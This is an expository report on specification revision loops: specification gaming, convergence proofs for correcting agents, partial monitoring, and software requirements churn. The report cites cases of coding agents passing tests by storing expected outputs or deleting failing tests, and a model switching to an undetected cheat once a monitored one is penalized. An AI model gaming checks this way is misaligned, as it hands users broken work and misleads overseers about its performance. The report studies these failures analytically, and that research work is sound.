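# The specification revision loop and how it fails when behavior is only partly observed

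## The loop of writing, observing and revising a specification

In software engineering and machine learning, a specification defines what a system should do or how it is scored. It can be a suite of tests for a program, a rubric for grading essays, a written behavior policy for a chatbot, or a formula that gives a robot points. People seldom get a specification right the first time, so they write one, run the system, look at what it does, and revise. This revision loop is ordinary practice and often works, but it can also end with a specification that produces good behavior only in the cases somebody checked.

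School homework illustrates most of the vocabulary. A teacher wants pupils to learn the material. This is the teacher's intent, meaning what the people writing a specification want, including what they have not yet put into words. Learning is hard to measure, so the teacher gives marks for correct answers. The marking scheme is the specification. It is also a proxy, because it stands in for the intent and matches it only partly. A pupil who copies a classmate's answers gets the marks but learns nothing. This is specification gaming, which is behavior that satisfies the letter of a specification but defeats its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the same example in *Specification gaming*, and had collected around 60 cases of such behavior from AI research.

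Three more terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback on its actions. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as "copy if a classmate's notebook is within reach, otherwise guess". A reward function is a numerical specification that assigns a value to each action in each situation, as the marks do for answers. Optimization is the search for a policy that scores well, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines its goal as maximizing the expected sum of rewards. When the specification is a reward, specification gaming is also called reward hacking. It can happen even when the optimizer works correctly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that the system is often maximizing the objective exactly as its designers wrote it.

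*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen language models, argues that people often cannot state their full expectations until a counterexample exposes an omission, and that such counterexamples are hard to predict. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues observed this among 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that rewrites programs to raise a score. The mathematicians typically launched a short run, looked at the results, and restarted with a changed problem statement or scoring function. One found that the system had redefined what the length of a list meant. Another spoke of learning "how you actually specify the objective". They were working on open research problems, where people's goals are probably less settled than in routine work, so the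 study is weak evidence of how often people elsewhere start out this unsure of what they want. It does show that the loop can both correct a specification and help its writers find out what they want.

### One turn of the loop

Number the rounds t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write Sₜ for the specification in round t. A round then has four steps:

1. The designers write Sₜ, which gives every possible policy a score.
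2. An optimizer searches for a policy with a high score under Sₜ and returns one, πₜ. The optimizer may be a training algorithm, a coding agent, or a contractor working to a checklist.
3. The designers look at part of what πₜ does. Call the part they see oₜ.
4. They compare oₜ with their intent. If they find a fault they revise the specification to Sₜ₊₁. If they find none, they leave it alone, and Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ.

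In short, Sₜ → πₜ → oₜ → Sₜ₊₁.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, gave a formal account of this cycle for robots. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a version in which a language model writes the reward functions. Researchers jokingly call the older manual version "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the algorithm that trains neural networks. The paper's example is a robot arm that should lift a cube and hold it at a marked height for two seconds. The reward is the sum of points for reaching the cube, lifting it and holding it. If the trained arm gets the cube to the right height but drops it immediately, the reviewer asks for a larger reward for holding, and the next round begins.

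Designers can revise a specification without changing the scoring rule. If the arm had exploited a bug in the simulated physics, the designers would more naturally have fixed the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* makes this distinction between flawed rewards and loosely constrained environments, but notes that the line is fuzzy. This report counts changing either one as revising the specification, because the reward and the environment together determine what earns a score.

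Designers learn how the policy actually behaves only at step 3 of the loop. Surfaced behavior is behavior that someone with the power to revise the specification has seen. Revisions can respond only to surfaced behavior and to faults that the designers foresee. After each revision, the optimizer finds a new policy, which may act differently in any situation, including those the designers checked in the previous round and found acceptable, so earlier observations may no longer hold.

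The loop can end in two senses, which are easy to confuse. It stops when a round passes without a revision because nobody sees a fault. It converges on intent when πₜ behaves well in all the situations that arise in use. A loop that has converged normally stops too, unless reviewers mistake good behavior for bad. But stopping guarantees convergence only if the reviewers have seen every situation and everything that matters about the behavior in each. Coverage, the usual measure of the first condition, is the share of situations that somebody has observed, weighted by how often they arise in use.

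Convergence in this sense does not require a perfect specification. The final version may still be a crude proxy, such as a few dozen tests and some prohibitions, as long as the optimizer finds a good policy under it. Convergence therefore depends on the optimizer. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution, far from the intended one, that a poorer algorithm would miss. So a specification that worked well for years can fail when a stronger optimizer is used.

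### Four strategies for one test suite

An invented example shows how the loop stops early. A company asks a coding agent to write a program that computes customers' ages from their birth dates. The score is the percentage of tests that pass, and the suite starts with 100 tests. The agent can use four strategies.

- Strategy A stores the expected output for every date in the test suite and computes nothing. It scores 100.
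- Strategy B is a half-finished program, delivered after the agent has deleted most of the tests that it fails. It scores 97.
- Strategy C computes ages correctly for birth dates from 1970 onward and wrongly for earlier ones, which appear nowhere in the suite. It scores 94.
- Strategy D is the intended program, correct for every date. It scores 90.

D, the intended program, comes last because it spells its error messages correctly, while ten of the tests have expected outputs copied from an older program, including its misspelled error messages. C happens to reproduce four of the misspellings. The Qwen Team found real test suites with similar typographical errors in the expected output.

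In the first round, the agent delivers A. A reviewer enters her own birth date, gets no answer, and opens the code to find a table of stored results. The team bans stored results, and the agent delivers B. The reviewers notice that the test suite has shrunk, so they ban deleting tests, and the agent delivers C. The reviewers, the oldest of whom are in their forties, try their own birth dates again and get the correct age each time. They have no complaints, so the team stops revising the specification.

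| Strategy | S₀: test score only | S₁: stored results out | S₂: deleting tests out as well | S₃: if reviewers see C's fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **100** | out | out | out |
| B | 97 | **97** | out | out |
| C | 94 | 94 | **94** | out |
| D | 90 | 90 | 90 | **90** |

The bold figure in each column marks the agent's choice. If one reviewer had tried her father's birth date, the team would have made one more revision and the agent would have delivered D. If a third of the customers have birth dates before 1970, the reviewers could have tried every date since 1970, reached a coverage of two thirds, and still stopped at C.

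Both bans were correct, but both were patches. Each ruled out one observed behavior and left in place what made it attractive, which is that a known and limited set of dates decides the score. The team's records would show some faults found and fixed and no open complaints whether the loop had ended at C or at D. The score doesn't help either, because it falls in every round, from 100 to 97 to 94, while the program gets better. The last step, to D, lowers it by four more points for an improvement that these reviewers would not have noticed.

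Where the loop ends also depends partly on luck, because it depends on how the specification happens to rank the strategies whose faults nobody can see. If D had scored 95, the same two bans would have led the agent to the intended program, even though the reviewers would have seen no more than they did.

All of these strategies have counterparts in real coding agents. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Their methods included changing the tests against explicit instructions (similar to B) and writing special cases for particular tests (A). *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 larger programming tasks, each with visible tests and held-out tests that the agents never saw. In one run, an agent that was supposed to write a C compiler instead produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs, which passed 97% of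 the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search procedure replaced it with the table because the table had the higher visible score.

Failures like C's seem to be more common than deliberate exploits. Zhao and colleagues classed few of the agents' programs as deliberate exploits and many more as failures of this sort. An SQL database in the same study passed every visible test and 35% of the held-out ones, because its features worked individually but failed in combination. A reviewer can recognize the table of stored outputs as wrong far more easily than a failure like C's.

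An experiment has also shown a model moving from a banned strategy to an unseen one. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained a language model on arithmetic puzzles that allowed several ways to cheat, only one of which the monitor could detect. Penalizing that cheat ended it, but the model then cheated in an undetected way on about 26% of attempts. The researchers note that a practitioner could wrongly conclude that such a model was not cheating. They chose settings in which penalties would backfire, so the result shows that this shift can happen, but not how often it does.

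The Qwen Team ran the loop on a larger scale. During training, a reviewing agent inspected samples of a coding model's work and added newly found shortcuts to a list, and the next round of training penalized every shortcut on it. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests by a listed shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that passed without a listed shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The loop may well have worked, but the same list was used for both the penalty and the measurement, so a shortcut that the reviewing agent had never recognized would count as a clean pass, just as C did.

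### Unseen situations and hidden attributes

The reviewers of the age program missed C's fault because they never tried an early birth date. If they had, they would have noticed the wrong age immediately. Their observation was incomplete because it did not cover every situation. He and Dragan give the example of a self-driving car whose engineers tune its reward on many traffic scenes. After deployment, the car meets a road layout that was in none of them.

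This can happen even under careful human supervision. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler that a Claude model had written under continuous human guidance. Its developers had worked against a respected suite of more than 900 programs, all of which the compiler passed. But it also silently accepted programs that break the rules of the language, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The suite contained only valid programs and checked whether they ran correctly, so it never tested whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

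Suppose instead that C computes every age correctly, including for early dates, but also writes each customer's birth date to a log file that anyone on the internet can read. Reviewers who check only the ages could test every date, reach 100% coverage, and still miss the leak. The leak is a hidden attribute, which is a property of behavior that matters to intent but that the evaluator cannot see even while observing that behavior.

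*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care robot whose task was to scratch a patient's itch. The robot scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Contact force is hard to judge from video, and more footage from the same camera would not have shown it. When two of the researchers rated recordings for whether the robot had completed its task, their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark scores for table-top manipulation, but only 0.36 for the care tasks. These figures are rough because there were only two raters, and the benchmark is itself a proxy.

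Both problems make oₜ smaller than the full behavior of πₜ. Unseen situations leave out whole cases, so the designers need more test cases or better-chosen ones. Hidden attributes are missing from every case, and observing them takes another instrument, such as a force sensor on the arm or an audit of what the program writes to disk. Coverage measures progress only on the first problem, so a team that uses it as the single figure for how much it has checked can report 100% while the log file is still open to the public.

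## Conditions under which revision reaches the intended behavior

In the age program example, a few points of test score determined whether the loop ended at the intended program. Two papers use stronger assumptions, and quite different models, to prove that revision reaches the intended behavior without relying on luck. In the first, a person corrects an agent after each noticeable mistake, and the proof bounds the number of these mistakes. In the second, the specification omits part of what people care about, and the proof shows when regular revision makes up for the omission. Both proofs assume a person who sees more than the reviewers of the age program did.

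### Correcting an agent until it stops making mistakes

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that acts for the same person in a long sequence of tasks. The person's reward in each task has two parts. One is specific to the task and known to the agent, such as points for parking a car in a narrow space. The other is the same in every task, and the person cannot write it down. For a driver, it would include courtesy, such as not boxing in the neighboring car. The agent has to infer this second part from what the person does, a problem called inverse reinforcement learning.

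In the simplest version, each option open to the agent is a list x of d numbers, called its features. The unknown part of the reward is a list θ* of d weights, each between −1 and 1, and the task adds its own known weights, R. An option's value is (θ* + R)·x, the sum of its features after each is multiplied by its combined weight. To fix the scale, the absolute values of an option's features sum to at most 1.

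Each task then has four steps:

1. The agent picks the option that would be best if its current estimate of θ* were correct.
2. The person compares this option with the best one available. The difference in value is the loss.
3. If the loss is no more than a tolerance ε, the person accepts the result and the agent keeps its estimate.
4. If the loss exceeds ε, the agent has made a mistake. The person demonstrates the best option, and the agent revises its estimate.

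This is the revision loop with the agent's estimate in place of Sₜ. The agent revises the estimate itself, and the person only has to notice a bad result and show a better one. The agent doesn't choose the tasks, and the proof holds even if an adversary chooses them.

To revise its estimate, the agent keeps track of a region that contains every list of weights that might still be correct, and uses the center of that region, c, as its estimate. Suppose the agent picked option x and the person demonstrated x′. Under the true weights, x′ is better by more than ε, so (θ* + R)·(x′ − x) > ε. Under the agent's estimate, x looked at least as good, so (c + R)·(x′ − x) ≤ 0. Subtracting the second line from the first removes R and leaves

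(θ* − c)·(x′ − x) > ε.

The true weights therefore lie on a known side of a flat cut through the center of the region. The agent discards the other half, finds the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains the remaining half, and takes the center of that ellipsoid as its new estimate.

The limit on mistakes comes from comparing volumes. The new ellipsoid bulges out around the half that it encloses, so a cut does not halve the volume, but it does divide it by at least e^(1/(2(d+1))). With ten weights, each mistake removes at least 4.4% of the volume. This cannot go on forever, because a cut never removes weights that are within ε/2 of the true ones. Even if the true weights sit in a corner of the permitted range, a ball of radius ε/4 always survives. The region starts as a ball of radius √d, so its volume can shrink by a factor of at most (4√d/ε)^d. Taking logarithms gives the maximum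 number of mistakes:

M ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε).

With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the logarithm of the total shrinkage is at most 48.4, and each mistake adds at least 1/22 to it. The agent can therefore make at most about 1,065 mistakes, regardless of how many tasks it faces.

Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every method makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. Their adversary asks about one weight at a time and sets the known reward so that the agent has about an even chance of being wrong. Each answer halves the range of possible values for that weight, and the adversary can go through all d weights about log(1/ε) times. In the example, d log(1/ε) is about 20, ignoring constants, which is far below 1,065.

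An agent that can choose its own tasks needs far fewer corrections. It can set the known rewards so that one demonstration reveals whether each weight lies above or below some threshold, which amounts to a binary search on all the weights at once. After four demonstrations, each weight lies in an interval of width 1/8, and the midpoint is within 0.1 of the truth however many weights there are. A fifth demonstration would also guarantee that losses stay below 0.1, since a loss can be up to twice the error in the weights. Real designers can seldom choose tasks so freely, but the difference between 4 and 1,065 shows why active queries can be useful. These are questions or test cases chosen because their answers should reveal the most about intent.

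### Mistakes that nobody notices

The bound of 1,065 applies only to mistakes that the person notices. Amin and colleagues defend this by saying that a suboptimal policy arguably should not count as a mistake if the human fails to realize it is suboptimal. That is reasonable when the aim is to avoid surprising a user, but less so for the program that writes customers' birth dates to a public file. Reviewers who check only the ages see no loss, so they demonstrate nothing and the file stays public, even though the theorem holds. The theorem guarantees that the loop will eventually stop, but it guarantees convergence, up to the tolerance ε, only if the person notices every loss above ε.

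Occasional inattention does much less harm than this. Suppose the person notices each mistake with probability p, independently of the others. There can still be at most 1,065 noticed mistakes, so the expected total is at most 1,065/p. That is 2,130 if the person notices half of them and 10,650 if the person notices a tenth. But if a hidden attribute keeps the person from ever noticing one kind of mistake, p is zero for that kind and the limit no longer applies.

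The agent may also fail to learn because its options are too similar. If every available option has the same value of some feature, or of some combination of features, then no choice among them reveals how much that feature or combination matters. Amin and colleagues show that in a fixed environment the agent may never recover its true weight. Suppose a car learns on roads without cyclists. The weight it gives to its distance from a cyclist when overtaking could be anything. This does no harm on those roads, where no decision depends on that weight, but it may do great harm when the first cyclist appears. Unlike a hidden attribute, which prevents learning, lack of variation only delays it, because the person can see and correct that first mistake. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on how bad the mistake is.

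The form of the correction also matters. In a more realistic version of the model, the person demonstrates a single run of good behavior instead of a complete policy. Amin and colleagues require this run to begin in the situation where the agent went wrong, because a person who started the task afresh might never reach it, and the demonstration would then be irrelevant to the fault. Single runs are also noisy, so the agent pools a batch of mistakes before each revision, and the bound rises to roughly d²/ε² (ignoring logarithmic factors).

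### Learning from an expert who acts every time

Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 drops the requirement that somebody notice mistakes. The agent recommends an option, then sees what an expert chose from the same menu, whether or not the recommendation was good. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent to a medical resident who watches an attending physician treat a series of patients. The resident sees each decision but never learns the criterion behind it or how much worse the resident's own choice would have been. The usual measure of success is regret, here the agent's total loss over all rounds.

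The regret bound in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) still grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so mistakes become rarer but their total loss has no limit. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) gave the first bound proportional to d that does not grow with the number of rounds, but its method is generally too slow to run. Cai and colleagues then found a fast algorithm with the same guarantee. Its total loss never exceeds 22d, however many rounds there are, on a scale where the worst possible loss in one round is 2.

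*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) lowered the order of the bound from d to √d, the best possible. For now this matters more to theory than to practice, because the constant in front of √d is about two million, and the bound of Cai and colleagues is smaller until d reaches about nine billion. Nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the √d rate.

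Dewasurendra's method also limits how often the agent can make a large mistake. With ten weights, at most about 70 rounds can have a loss above 1/16, when losses run from 0 to 1. Amin and colleagues use a different scale, so the comparison with 1,065 is rough, but the limit grows like d log(1/ε), as their lower bound does.

A finite total loss does not imply a finite number of errors, since infinitely many losses can have a finite sum if they shrink fast enough. Sakaue notes that the √d result does not guarantee finitely many errors. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) gives that guarantee, but assumes that a uniform margin separates the best option from the rest. An endless series of ever smaller errors would be good enough for most practical purposes.

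The expert in these models need not be perfect. Cai and colleagues assume only that the expert's choice is at least as good as the agent's, and they also allow some choices that are worse. If C is the total amount by which the expert's choices fall short of the agent's recommendations, the bound on the agent's losses rises by a fixed multiple of C. But the agent has to know an upper limit on C in advance. The algorithm takes smaller steps as it learns, and its estimate can move only a limited total distance. An adversary that exceeds the assumed limit on C can use false corrections to push the estimate so far off that the remaining steps can't bring it back. The agent would then keep losing even with honest corrections in every later round.

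With these results, reviewers no longer have to spot faults, but somebody has to show a good choice in every round. For a coding agent, somebody would have to write each program by hand, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. Demonstrations have an advantage with hidden attributes. A competent programmer would not write birth dates to a public file, and an agent could learn this from the programmer's code even if no reviewer could find the leak in the agent's code. This works only if the agent's features include where the data goes.

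### Specifications that leave something out

In the models so far, the agent has a weight for everything the person cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an agent that lacks some of these weights. In its model, the state of the world has several attributes, and people's utility increases with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The specification includes only some of the attributes, and a robot keeps changing the world to improve those.

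In their example, the designers of a system that recommends content care about four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100, a constraint that represents users' finite attention and the finite space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement, so the proxy is A + B.

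For example, suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), where utility is 18. Suppose also that the robot raises A and B by one point a week for as long as it can, taking any resources it needs equally from C and D.

| Week | A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 1 | 4 | 5.8 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
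| 3 | 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises every week, but utility peaks in week 2, at the highest value the constraint allows, and ends well below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum, because the robot could give up any remaining amount to gain a little more of one the proxy includes. Including more attributes in the proxy reduces the loss in this example, but with any three, utility still ends at 17.3, below 18.

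Their general theorem gives two conditions under which a fixed, incomplete proxy must eventually push utility below any given level. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. The second condition can easily fail. If C and D could not drop below 5 in the example, the robot would stop at (5, 5, 5, 5) and the incomplete proxy would have done no harm.

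Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about fixed specifications. For objectives that score only outcomes, they prove a lower bound on the number of bits that designers must supply in advance to make a very capable agent safe. The bound is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes that designers must list so that the agent can achieve one of them. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, they suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. Their main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This probably makes the problem look harder than it is, although they argue that the conclusion still holds under a partial relaxation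 of the assumption. They agree that designers can usually patch any single failure once they have identified it, but leave open whether continual updating would avert catastrophe.

### Revising the proxy at regular intervals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze updating with an interactive model in which a human looks at the entire state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. These reviews alone guarantee nothing, because a sufficiently wasteful robot could destroy a huge amount of D for a tiny gain in A before the first one. The only safe policy is therefore to switch the robot off immediately.

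Revision helps once the robot is efficient, meaning it reduces an unmentioned attribute only to free resources for a mentioned one. The human then builds the proxy from the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources. In the example these are the attributes with the lowest values, so A and B are the right choice at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that raising the value of such a proxy also raises true utility, as long as the world stays close enough to its state when the human chose the proxy.

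The robot must therefore change the world slowly relative to how often a human reviews the system. In the table, A and B stop being the best choice in week 2. A human who reviews every week can stop the robot then, with utility at 20. One who reviews every four weeks would not look until utility had fallen to 16.

These assumptions guarantee improvement, but reaching the best possible state also requires the robot to hold every unmentioned attribute fixed during each round. The human names the attributes that yield the most and the least utility per unit of resources, and the robot rebalances those two. If the state again starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), the first round rebalances A and C, raising utility to 19.49. The second rebalances B and D, raising it to 19.97, and two more rounds reach (5, 5, 5, 5), with utility 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot leave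 a large and unknown set of attributes unchanged.

The following variation is invented and does not come from their paper. Suppose nobody can see D and the robot doesn't hold it fixed. The reviewers judge the system by its visible utility, A + B + C, which starts at 12. They can review it as often as they like, and they approve only changes that increase visible utility. Visible utility can then rise to 17.3, with A, B and C at 5.8 each and D at 0, while true utility falls from 18 to 17.3. The system could pass through the ideal state, (5, 5, 5, 5), along the way, but visible utility there is only 15, so the reviewers would still have reason to continue.

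More frequent reviews would not help them, because every review would show progress. Holding D fixed would help even if D stayed invisible, because the robot would then raise visible utility to 13.9 with D still at 6, for a true utility of 19.9. So an invisible attribute does little damage if the optimizer cannot trade it away.

### When feedback is too poor to learn from

Partial monitoring theory describes when a learner in the reviewers' position can ever find out what it needs to know. In each round, the learner picks an action and the environment picks an outcome. Together these determine a loss, which the learner never sees, and a signal, which it does. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. In *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) completed a proof that every finite game of this kind belongs to one of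 four classes.

A spam filter illustrates the classes. The filter labels each email "spam" or "not spam", and a wrong label carries a penalty of 1. It receives no feedback on these labels, but it can also answer "don't know", which carries a fixed penalty c and reveals whether the email was spam.

| Class | Version of the spam filter | Growth of regret over n emails | Rough size for a million emails |
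|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | "Don't know" is free | none | 0 |
| Easy | "Don't know" costs at most 1/2 | √n | 1,000 |
| Hard | "Don't know" costs more than 1/2 | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | There is no "don't know" | n | 1,000,000 |

The sizes ignore constants and logarithmic factors. The threshold is 1/2 because a random guess has an average loss of 1/2. Below it, asking is sometimes the best action anyway. Above it, the filter takes on extra loss to get information each time it asks, so it asks less often. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) describes this as the difference between a small and a large loss in exchange for information.

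The last row can be proved with two streams of a million emails, one all spam and the other all legitimate. Without "don't know", the filter must label every email as spam or legitimate. It receives identical signals from both streams, so it must behave identically on both, and each label it gives is wrong in exactly one of them. The expected errors in the two streams therefore add up to a million, so at least one stream has 500,000 or more expected errors. A filter that could distinguish the streams would make none.

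Under Lattimore and Szepesvári's general test, a game is learnable if the signals determine the difference in loss between actions that compete to be the best. For the spam filter, labeling an email "spam" instead of "not spam" changes the loss by −1 if the email is spam and by +1 if it isn't. The two signals that follow "don't know" distinguish these cases, so the game is learnable. The signals that follow the other two actions are the same for every email, so they cannot reveal the difference. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) shows that games in a broader class are hopeless for the same reason, when the learner cannot tell which of several actions is best. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) gives the same three rates for learnable and hopeless games in a related setting with an adversary.

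The reviewers who cannot see D are playing a hopeless game, as are those who check only the ages while the program leaks birth dates. The same problem arises when language models learn from human feedback under partial observation. The game becomes learnable if the team adds an action that produces a different signal, such as a disk audit for the leak. The audit may be too expensive to run routinely, but running it occasionally is enough.

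The theory is optimistic in assuming that the learner knows in advance how actions and outcomes determine losses and signals. A team that has never thought of log files doesn't know that it needs an audit, or that its game is hopeless.

### Five conditions

Taken together, the proofs and counterexamples suggest that a revision loop can reach the intended behavior if it meets five conditions.

1. Intent is expressible and stable. The specification must be able to represent what people want, at least closely enough to produce good behavior. This need not mean a simple weighted sum, since Dewasurendra's result extends to rewards that a neural network computes, at a cost that grows with the number of parameters. Stability is the harder half. Each of the guarantees above assumes an intent that stays the same throughout, whereas the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve were still working out what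 they wanted.

2. People notice mistakes. They can miss some at random and still succeed more slowly, but they cannot be blind to a whole kind of mistake. An expert who demonstrates a good choice every time can take the place of a reviewer who notices faults.

3. Corrections are informative. The available options have to differ in the respects that matter, and a correction has to address the situation where the fault occurred. False corrections must stay within a limit that the learner has allowed for.

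4. Earlier fixes persist. In the algorithm of Amin and colleagues, the new ellipsoid lets some discarded weights back in, but its volume shrinks with every correction and never grows again. Language-model agents are less reliable. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tests a method by which an agent repairs its own mistakes and stores the lessons, using 185 earlier mistakes from three benchmarks. Of the repairs, 76.9% still held when the agent met the task a second time and 67.3% the third time. The figures for the same agent without the method were 52.4% and 42.9%. So even with a method designed for the purpose, about a third of the fixes had failed by the third encounter. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) adds a theoretical worry: guarantees about regret assume a fixed rule for learning from corrections, and an agent that can modify itself could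 weaken that rule.

5. Review keeps pace with change. The system must not move beyond the range where the current specification is adequate before somebody looks again. If a mistake is irreversible, even an immediate review comes too late, and a guarantee of at most 1,065 mistakes is worth little when the first could be fatal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore has the agent ask a mentor before it acts in an unfamiliar situation. It also sets a stricter target, under which the agent's total regret must shrink toward zero as the run gets longer.

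## Why specifications change, as seen in software requirements

The convergence proofs assume that people's intent stays fixed while they revise the specification. Software engineers' decades of revision records show that intent often changes too. Their specifications are usually requirements, which state what a program must do, such as "log users out after 30 minutes without activity".

Requirements churn, also called requirements volatility, is the rate at which a project adds, changes or deletes requirements. A common measure divides the total of these edits in a period by the number of requirements at its start. If a project starts the month with 200 requirements, then adds 12, rewrites 14 and deletes 4, its churn for the month is 15%. This measure counts a corrected typo the same as a change that reverses the requirement's purpose, and the result depends on whether the team writes one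 long requirement or five short ones.

Researchers often lack such counts, so they ask people to rate the volatility of their projects instead. Zowghi and Nurmuliani (2002), in *A Study of the Impact of Requirements Volatility on Software Project Performance*, sent a questionnaire to 430 Australian companies and received complete answers about 52 recent projects. Respondents rated statements about, for example, whether requirements had fluctuated late in the project and whether the people involved had struggled to agree on them. Volatility correlated at −0.41 with finishing on time and −0.31 with finishing within budget, so it accounts for roughly 17% of the variation in the first and 10% in the second.

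These correlations do not show that churn makes projects late. The respondents answered from memory, knowing how their projects had ended, and a project that overruns for some other reason gives its requirements more time to change. *Requirements Change* (Davis, Nurmuliani and colleagues, 2008) reports that many studies link requirements change to higher costs, delays and defects, but that none had examined the effects of not making the changes. A team that refused every change might finish on time but deliver software that does not meet its users' needs.

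Zowghi and Nurmuliani also asked when requirements had changed. Most respondents reported a high level of change during the initial analysis, and users changed their minds again after seeing early prototypes. The level then fell, but rose slightly during coding and in-house testing. People seem to revise requirements after they get something new to look at.

### Three causes of revision

A count of changes does not reveal why people made them. Suppose a hospital revises its rule about logging users out. It might do so for any of three reasons:

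- Misstatement: the text failed to express what its writers meant. They meant 30 minutes without activity, but wrote "30 minutes after login".
- Discovery: use revealed a need that nobody had recognized. Nurses lose half-written notes when the program logs them out, and nobody had thought about drafts.
- Changed need: the need itself is different now. A new privacy law requires logout after ten minutes.

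Only misstatements clearly fit the idea that each version of the specification gets closer to a fixed intent. When a need changes, a correct specification becomes wrong without anyone having made a mistake. Discoveries are harder to place, because intent includes what people have not yet put into words. If the hospital's managers would have asked for saved drafts as soon as somebody raised the question, the need was arguably part of their intent all along. If their answer would have depended on which version of the program they had been using, they had no settled intent for the loop to approach.

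In practice, these causes occur together. *Requirements Volatility in Software Architecture Design* (Aaramaa, Dasanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from 2014 with 15 people who designed software at one company. Customers' needs changed, and so did the company's understanding of the technology. Some requirements were only the name of a feature. Managers also gave priority to the biggest customers, so the list of requirements could change because a different customer's intent now counted for more, even if no customer wanted anything new.

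### Requirements discovered in flight

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory file an anomaly report whenever a spacecraft behaves differently from what they expected, even if it turns out to be working as specified. Lutz and Mikulski analyzed 463 reports from tests of the twin Mars Exploration Rovers in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004). They compared these with reports from seven spacecraft already in flight, using classifications they had made in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*. The comparison included only flight reports that the projects had ranked as critical.

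| What the report revealed | What the team changed | Rover tests (463 reports) | Flight (189 critical reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | Software | 46 | 11 |
| Missing requirement | Operating procedure | 3 | 7 |
| Misunderstanding | Documents | 5 | 3 |
| Misunderstanding | Nothing | 26 | 4 |

The misunderstandings resemble misstatements. The software met its requirements, but the documents had not prepared people for its behavior. On one instrument, "deploy" meant closing the cover and "stow" meant opening it. One tester assumed that a unit would reject commands sent while it was off, but it executed them when it restarted.

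Lutz and Mikulski's *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* examines 11 new software requirements that arose in flight. None of them corrected an earlier requirement that had been wrong. Seven came from discovering that the software had to handle rare events, such as a cloud of debris that temporarily kept a spacecraft from working out its position. The other four compensated for hardware that had failed or had unexpected limits, such as a damaged solar panel that could not deploy as planned. In those four cases, the software's task had changed but the mission's goals had not, so whether a revision reflects a changed need depends on whether one describes the intent at the level of the software or the mission.

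Lutz and Mikulski took the absence of corrected requirements as a sign that testing before launch had worked well. They also could not easily see how a better requirements process would have prevented the remaining changes. Ordinary software gets much less testing before release, so a larger share of its later revisions probably correct misstated requirements.

Measuring churn would have missed much of what these engineers learned. Only 46 of the 80 rover reports in the table led to a new software requirement. Another 26 were misunderstandings that changed nothing, so they would not appear in a count of revisions, but Lutz and Mikulski warn that operators could make the same mistakes during the mission.

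### When seeing a solution changes the problem

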